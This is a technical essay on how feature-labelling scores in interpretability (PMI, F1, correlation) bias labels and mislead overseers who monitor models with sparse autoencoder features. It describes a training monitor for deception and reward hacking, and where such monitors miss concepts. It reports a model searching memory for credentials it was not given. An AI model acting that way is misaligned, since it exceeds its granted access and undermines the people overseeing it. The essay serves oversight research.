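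Precision does surprisingly well for a score that can't distinguish "dog" from "pet", probably because most of the candidate labels don't contain one another. On ViT-B/16 with only the 1,000 object classes, precision, recall, F1 and weighted PMI all score .9989, because they rank labels identically when classes are equally common. When the 400 broader categories are added, recall drops to .083, weighted PMI to .757, precision to .859 and F1 to .876, while correlation stays at .940. The larger label set is a much better guide to feature labelling, where candidates range from broad labels like "text" to narrow ones like "demurrage".

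Output neurons are also unusually clean, since training pushes each of them to match one class. The detectors of bird attributes added to CLIP are messier, and on them weighted PMI scored .209 and correlation .468. Oikarinen and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on this experiment, because hidden neurons may differ systematically.

The deletion and addition tests included hidden neurons, whose correct labels are unknown. The tests instead used the label with the highest intersection over union, which somewhat favors that score and F1. Both scores detected missing labels for 100% of the hidden neurons in ResNet-50, compared with about 95% of the output neurons in ViT-B/16.

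Passing the deletion and addition tests doesn't guarantee that a score works. Cosine similarity passes, but when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of the bird-attribute neurons, its result in the known-function experiment fell from .90 to .04. Correlation was unaffected because it subtracts the average first. A combination of recall and inverse AUC also passes both idealised tests, but it scored .889 on ViT-B/16 with human-annotated labels and .008 when a model judged which labels applied.

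### Comparisons of labelling methods

A labelling method includes much more than its score, so researchers have also compared the finished labels. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) gave each label to an image generator and checked whether the resulting pictures activated the neuron more than ordinary photographs did. They measured the difference by inverse AUC, which they call AUC, and by a version of mean activation difference. For output neurons with known classes, the correct labels had an AUC of .98 or .99, and random labels scored slightly under .5, about chance.

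They then labelled 50 neurons in each of six networks with MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, a method that chooses the dataset label with the best AUC. The table gives averages over the networks in their study and in the crowdsourced study by Oikarinen and colleagues, which measured correlation across all images in two networks.

| Method | AUC on generated images | Correlation, labels judged by a model | Correlation, labels judged mainly by people |
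|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | .56 | .06 | not tested |
| CLIP-Dissect | .89 | .19 | .16 |
| INVERT | .88 | .16 | .12 |
| MAIA (language-model agent) | not tested | .14 | .12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect (language model) | not tested | .13 | .12 |
| Linear Explanations, one concept | not tested | .27 | .19 |

CLIP-Dissect's AUC is high, but it can't show whether the labels are too specific. Both of CoSy's measures fail the missing-labels test, because they depend only on whether pictures of the label activate the neuron, not on what else does. If a neuron fires on all pets, generated pictures of dogs would give "dog" an excellent score. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that this is hard to avoid with generated images. The ordinary photographs count as lacking the label even when some have it, so a measure sensitive to missing labels would unfairly penalise good labels.

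MILAN's result is more informative, because labels that are too general do lower these measures. Kopf and colleagues report MILAN labels such as "white areas", "nothing" and "similar patterns". The label "nothing" gives an image generator little to depict, which probably lowered MILAN's scores, but MILAN also came last among the one-concept methods in the crowdsourced study's model-judged comparison, which used no generated images. Its low λ of 0.2 may contribute to such labels. Poor scores can have other causes, though, since FALCON, which doesn't use mutual information, also did about as badly as chance in CoSy's tests on a smaller network.

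For the human comparison, Oikarinen and colleagues had two online workers judge 90 images per neuron and label, for 100 neurons in each network. The sampling method and a better way of combining ratings cut the estimated cost from $108,000 to $720. Workers made errors on about 13% of images. At that rate, a label that applies to one image in a thousand would get about 130 false matches for every image it fits. The researchers therefore combined the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the label was to apply. In one version, this estimate came from SigLIP, an image-text model.

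Linear Explanations, which ranked first, comes from the same research group as the study, and the winning version also uses SigLIP to choose labels. This could have favoured it, but it still ranked first on both networks when the prior estimate was the same for every image. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute its lead to fitting the full range of activations, whereas methods that use only the strongest ones can produce labels that are too specific. Even the best correlations are low, so a single concept leaves most of a typical neuron's behaviour unexplained.

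In their experiments on ResNet-50, Yan and colleagues found that CLIP-Dissect preferred more abstract labels than NetDissect did, including "fostering" and "bibliographic". CLIP-Dissect therefore does not seem to produce mainly narrow labels, as SoftWPMI's λ of 1 might suggest it would. Its list of common English words and the floor under its probabilities both limit the advantage of rare labels, and an abstract word may fit a varied set of 100 images better than a concrete one. These examples are too few to establish a general tendency, but they are a reason not to assume that every method with mutual information in its formula has the same bias.

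Researchers have continued to use SoftWPMI since the 2025 tests. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*, published that September, uses it because the original CLIP-Dissect did. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* proposes a way to catch labels that fit several features equally well, which the 2025 tests miss because they examine one neuron at a time. It would compare texts that activate a feature with texts that activate only a similar one, and check whether the label distinguishes them. This would take roughly 32 times as much computation as an ordinary prediction score, and the paper does not test the method.

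## How biased labels mislead people who oversee a model

People who oversee a model, such as safety researchers at the company that built it, may use feature labels to look for a dangerous concept, rule one out, or decide which features to change. The mistakes that biased labels cause depend on whether the labels are too narrow or too broad, and on whether the overseer starts from the label or from the feature's activity.

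### Reading a label in either direction

Suppose an overseer expects the shipping feature to be active on every passage that fits its label and on no others. The table shows the number of errors in a million passages.

| Label | Predicted activations | False alarms | Missed activations, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "formal writing" | 100,000 | 99,050 (99%) | 50 (5%) |
| "legal documents" | 2,000 | 1,200 (60%) | 200 (20%) |
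| "maritime salvage law" | 20 | 2 (10%) | 982 (98.2%) |
| "demurrage" | 1 | 0 | 999 (99.9%) |

An overseer who tested the label "maritime salvage law" on passages about salvage would find the feature active on nine out of ten, and might think the label excellent. To find the 982 activations the label misses, the overseer would have to start from passages that activate the feature.

In monitoring, a program records which features fire, and the overseer reads their labels to learn what the model is processing. The chance that a label fits when its feature fires is the label's recall. When the shipping feature fires, the label "maritime salvage law" is wrong 98.2% of the time. "Formal writing" would be right 95% of the time but would tell the overseer very little. PMI doesn't account for recall, so it is a particularly poor way to choose labels for a monitor.

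Anthropic ran a monitor of this kind while training Claude Mythos Preview and described it in the model's system card (a safety report published with a model) in April 2026. Its researchers listed concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress. An automated pipeline built contrastive pairs for each concept and used them to find matching SAE features. The monitor flagged any training transcript on which the peak activation of one of these features was in the top 1% relative to a calibration set. A Claude-based program grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where the feature had fired for a mundane reason, such as the model reading about the concept. People reviewed the most concerning groups.

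The description of the method includes no score for the labels, by mutual information or any other measure. The main evidence for a label was that the feature responded to the contrastive pairs. This shows that the feature fires on the concept, but it is much weaker evidence of what else the feature fires on.

In one flagged episode, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" feature fired as it considered this, and Anthropic took this to mean that the model represented the workaround as morally wrong. That reading is reasonable if nearly all of the feature's strong activations involve guilt. If the feature also fires on awkward workarounds in general, the episode is much less interesting. An overseer can confirm from the transcript what the model did to the files, but not which description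 of the feature is right.

### Searching for a worrying concept

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* describes an audit to find out whether networks still develop neurons for faces when they are trained on images with faces blurred for privacy. The MILAN team labelled neurons in 12 networks trained on a blurred version of ImageNet, and the same neurons in networks trained on the ordinary version. They searched the labels for "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" and "mouth", then inspected every match by hand. They reported 213 face neurons in the networks trained on ordinary images and 142 in those trained on blurred images.

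The audit supports the conclusion that blurring doesn't prevent face neurons, because people inspected the matches and a few genuine ones are enough to support it. The size of the reduction is less certain. The inspectors never saw neurons whose labels contained none of the five words, and MILAN makes such errors, such as "athletes" for a neuron that a person labelled "the crowd". If the search found 80% of the face neurons in the ordinary networks but only 60% in the blurred ones, the true totals would be about 266 and 237, and the reduction would be 11% instead of a third. Inspecting a random sample of the unmatched neurons would have given an estimate of these rates.

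The team also found neurons that seemed to prefer female faces or Asian faces. This result is more worrying for privacy, but it needs more evidence than 15 exemplars per neuron. If half of the faces in the images were women's, a neuron with no preference would have at least 12 women among its 15 exemplars about 1.8% of the time. Among 142 such face neurons, two or three would be expected to do so by chance.

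### Ruling a concept out

If a search of the labels finds no match, the overseer has nothing to inspect, even if the model has a feature for the concept. Suppose a model has three features for deception, and each label has an even chance of mentioning deception. If the errors are independent, all three labels will miss it one time in eight. The errors probably aren't independent, because the same method produced all three labels. A method biased towards narrow labels might produce "forged signatures", "card tricks" and "phishing emails", and a keyword search for "deception" would find none of them. A search by meaning would find these labels, but not a narrow label that gives no hint of the wider concept.

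Broad labels can hide a concept too. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels. One feature was labelled as being about web development instructions, but texts written to fit the label didn't activate it at all. Another was labelled "third-person singular verbs", although its trigger was the word "Hates" in film titles. An overseer looking for features related to films or hatred would have missed it. These cases were chosen to show the strengths of the paper's own labelling method, so they don't show how common such errors are.

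It is safer to start from the concept, as Anthropic did with its contrastive pairs, than from the labels. OpenAI did something similar when investigating models that misbehave after fine-tuning. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) explains that the first step was to select the features whose activations differed most between the models before and after fine-tuning. A bad label can't remove a feature from this selection. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* used an SAE with two million features to study a model fine-tuned on bad advice. Several of the features that had increased most were related to misaligned personas, and interventions linked them causally to the misbehaviour.

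Even this can't fully rule out that the model has learned a concept, because an SAE may have no feature for it or the chosen texts may not elicit it.

### Labels that many features share

An accurate label can still fail to identify a feature if other features share it. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, published in May 2026, calls this a collision. Of the 722 features studied, 101 are labelled "plural nouns", and these come from 18 layers and four kinds of component. Identifying one feature among the 722 takes log₂ 722, or about 9.5 bits. The 235 different labels provide about 6.65 of these bits on average.

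When dozens of features share the label "plural nouns", the label can easily mislead someone who tests one of them by deleting it. If the model's behaviour doesn't change, the overseer may conclude that plural nouns play no part in it, when the other features with that label are still contributing to it.

The figures may exaggerate the problem for a typical overseer. Many features in the collection come from the same conceptual region, which makes repeated labels more likely. An overseer also usually knows which layer a feature is in, and 60 of the 106 labels used more than once occur in at least two layers, so knowing the layer would distinguish some features that share a label. But larger SAEs make the task harder. Identifying one feature among a million takes about 20 bits, and 235 labels can provide at most 7.9.

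Ordinary prediction scores don't reveal collisions, where several features share a label. Two features that fire on the same inputs and have the same label get the same score, which can be high. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* suggests dividing a label's score by the number of features that share it, which would reduce a score of .95 for "plural nouns" to .009. This correction is easy to compute but crude, since rewording half of the labels as "nouns in the plural" would roughly double the scores.

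Features are less likely to share a label when labels are narrow, so PMI would probably score well on this measure. That is only weak evidence in its favor, because giving each feature a random but unique name would score the full 9.5 bits.

### Deciding which features are understood

An overseer with limited time might inspect only the features whose labels score poorly. If the score is PMI, these can be the wrong features to inspect. Suppose a common feature fires on 10% of inputs and its label has a precision and recall of .90. Its PMI is log₂ (.90 / .10), or 3.17 bits. The shipping feature with the label "formal writing" scores 3.25 bits. With a threshold of 3.2 bits, the overseer would re-examine the common feature and skip the shipping feature, even though 99% of the "formal writing" label's positive predictions are false alarms. Squared PMI ranks the two labels correctly, with −0.30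 bits for the common feature's label and −6.79 bits for the shipping feature's.

The same error can affect claims about a whole model. If a company counts features as "understood" when their labels pass a PMI threshold, switching to an SAE whose features fire less often could raise the count even if the labels were no better.

### Choosing features to delete or amplify

A narrow label makes a change to a feature look safer than it is. Someone who deletes the shipping feature to remove knowledge of maritime salvage law would expect to affect about 20 passages in a million, but the deletion would alter the model's processing of 1,000. Someone who deletes the feature because it is labeled "formal writing" would overestimate how many passages the deletion affects, since 99% of formal writing doesn't activate the feature.

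The MILAN team tested whether labels could help repair a model. They trained an image classifier on ten classes with 1,000 pictures each, and wrote the correct class name in the corner of half the pictures. In the test pictures, the name was random and usually wrong. The classifier got 58.8% of these right, compared with 69.9% for pictures without the misleading text.

Of the 1,024 neurons the team examined, 300 had labels containing "text", "word" or "letter". The team removed each of these 300 neurons on its own to measure how much accuracy fell on ordinary validation pictures. They then deleted the neurons cumulatively, starting with those whose removal had reduced accuracy least. After 13 deletions, accuracy on the misleading pictures had risen by 4.9 points, a little under half of the accuracy lost because of the text.

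The team used misleading pictures to decide when to stop deleting neurons. Without those pictures, the gain was 3.1 points, which is a fairer estimate for an overseer who doesn't know in advance what will go wrong. When the team ranked all the neurons in the same way, regardless of label, the gain was less than 1 point. So the labels helped, but they only narrowed the choice to 300 neurons, and measurements of each neuron's effect determined which 13 to delete. A better control would have repeated the procedure on random sets of 300 neurons, since the least important neurons in the whole network may have little effect on anything.

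### Whether good labels predict the effects of a change

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on three language models and compared label scores with how well steering worked. Steering means amplifying a feature to push a model's output towards the concept in the feature's label. The label score was detection accuracy. For steering, a judge rated how well the output included the concept, followed the instruction and read as fluent text.

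The two scores had a Kendall rank correlation of .298, so in a random pair of the SAEs, the one with the better label score also steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs (.54) and disappeared for the densest.

Wang and colleagues then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. The correlation between an SAE's label score and how much this selection improved its steering was −.069, indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective features. This goes too far, because they measured improvement as a percentage of each SAE's original steering score. An SAE that steered badly at first had more room to improve, so better labels could still correlate with better steering after the selection.

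Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, found a much closer link for carefully chosen labels. They took candidate labels from the tags users attach to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums and matched them to features of Gemma 2 9B by calibrated F1, a version of F1 that adjusts for how common each label is. On several forums, steering with the matched features worked about as well as LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, though prompting the model still worked better. Leaving out the pipeline's direct test of each feature's effect on the output made only a modest difference, so the labels provided most of the information.

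Jørgensen and Hansen wanted both precision and recall to be high because a label with only one of them high is probably a broader or narrower category than the right one. They also required at least 50 posts with the label, and the shipping feature shows how much may depend on this minimum.

| Label | Passages to which it applies | Calibrated F1 |
|---|---|---|
| "demurrage" | 1 | .67 |
| "maritime salvage law" | 20 | .62 |
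| "legal documents" | 2,000 | .50 |
| "formal writing" | 100,000 | .02 |

Adjusting for label frequency brings back the preference for rare labels, and only the minimum of 50 puts "legal documents" first. Jørgensen and Hansen, however, found their results particularly sensitive to this minimum and to the setting that controls the adjustment.

Their results don't really contradict those of Wang and colleagues. They kept only the 50 best pairs of features and labels, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged over randomly chosen features. An excellent label may be good evidence of what a feature does to the output, even if a slightly better score adds little evidence.

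*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that observed activations and outputs don't generally determine the effect of an intervention. Ordinary text moves a model's activations only in certain directions, so two models could give identical outputs on all of that text and still respond differently when an intervention pushes their activations in a new direction. Label scores use only observed activity, so they can't generally determine an intervention's effect either.

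A gradient can supply the missing information. It measures how the output would respond to a small change in the activations, and computing it takes one backward pass through the model for each prompt. When Guo and colleagues deleted single features from four models, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of cases where anything changed. A linear prediction from observed activity was right in only 17–35%. The linear method scored below half partly because it read only the last token, where many of the features never fired, and a prediction of no change counted as wrong. However, the gradient became inaccurate for most features when steering reached five times their maximum activation.

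In one transcript from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model searched a computer's memory for credentials it hadn't been given, and an "unsafe and risky code" feature fired. Amplifying this feature often led the model to recognise the task as unsafe and refuse, although the label suggests that amplification would encourage the search. Suppressing the feature also reduced the search, because the model then went about the task by ordinary means. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative attitude to it. The label may describe the feature's activity well but omit the attitude.

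Labels based on what a feature writes into the model should be a better guide to its effects. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* tested features whose most promoted tokens closely resembled one another. In 88–100% of pairs, deleting such a feature changed the score of its top token more than deleting a comparable feature did. But only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models met the paper's standard for a coherent set of tokens.

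Choosing features by their activity can also work. *ScopeSAE* (2026) selected features that were more active on either helpful or harmful responses, and steering with them moved the model's behaviour in the expected direction. But the advantage over random active features can be small. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, changing the selected features shifted the margin between answers by .187 on average, compared with .146 for random active features. Fewer than 0.2% of the interventions on wrong answers corrected them.

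### Labels as leads, and what checking costs

Many researchers would reply that people should check a label before trusting it. The MILAN team calls its descriptions partial and potentially noisy, and presents them as a complement to expert review. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* follows this approach in its manual inspection of 200 features of a Llama model, which used labels written by Claude alongside measurements of how each feature affected the model's answers.

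This is a good defence of labels when the overseer follows up every match, but it doesn't help with features that never come up in the search, or with those the overseer treats as understood because of a high score. Narrow labels are therefore more dangerous than broad ones in a search, because the overseer can at least notice the time a broad label wastes.

Checking can also be a lot of work. Anthropic's researchers explain in the Transformer Circuits Thread that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about syntax or other matters irrelevant to safety. Even a high threshold can leave many transcripts to check. A monitor that flags the top 1% of transcripts for each of 50 unrelated features will flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts.

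Checking recall for a single feature takes fairly little work, since it only requires judging whether the label fits each passage in a random sample of those that activate the feature. In a sample of 100 passages, "legal documents" should fit about 80, which gives a 95% interval of .71 to .87 for its recall. "Maritime salvage law" should fit about two, which would put its recall below .08 and show that the label is far too narrow. At 100 judgements per feature, checking 20 features that matter to a decision requires 2,000 judgements, while checking all 131,000 features of a large SAE would require about 13 million.

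Measuring precision takes more work because it requires passages that fit the label, and these may be rare. Only one passage in 500 is a legal document, so finding 100 of them by random sampling would take about 50,000 judgements. Using existing tags can avoid much of this work. Jørgensen and Hansen could run their whole experiment for most forums within 24 hours on a single machine with H100 processors.

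### What to report with a label

A label should come with the four counts behind it, its precision and recall, and an interval for each. The records for two of the shipping feature's labels would look like this.

| | "legal documents" | "maritime salvage law" |
|---|---|---|
| Passages in the probe set | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Feature active | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Label applies | 2,000 | 20 |
| Both | 800 | 18 |
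| Precision (95% interval) | .40 (.38 to .42) | .90 (.68 to .99) |
| Recall (95% interval) | .80 (.77 to .82) | .018 (.011 to .028) |

The record should also identify the text in the probe set and who or what judged the label. A label's precision on general web text may be much higher or lower than its precision on the conversations an overseer monitors. If several passages come from the same document, the intervals will be too narrow unless they account for this.

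Counts matter because a label can look perfect on a small sample. Jiang and colleagues had a language model write each label from ten phrases that activated the feature and ten that didn't, then kept the labels fixed. If someone checked the label "formal writing" on samples of this size, it would have about a 21% chance of fitting all ten active passages and none of the ten inactive ones. A reader who saw only "20 out of 20 correct" would have no reason to suspect that the label's precision was .0095.

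The record should also include a score, such as F1 or correlation, on held-out inputs from new documents, with its own interval. Nobody should revise the label after seeing these inputs. If someone plans to delete or amplify the feature, Guo and colleagues recommend also reporting the estimated effect of that change, with an interval from held-out prompts.
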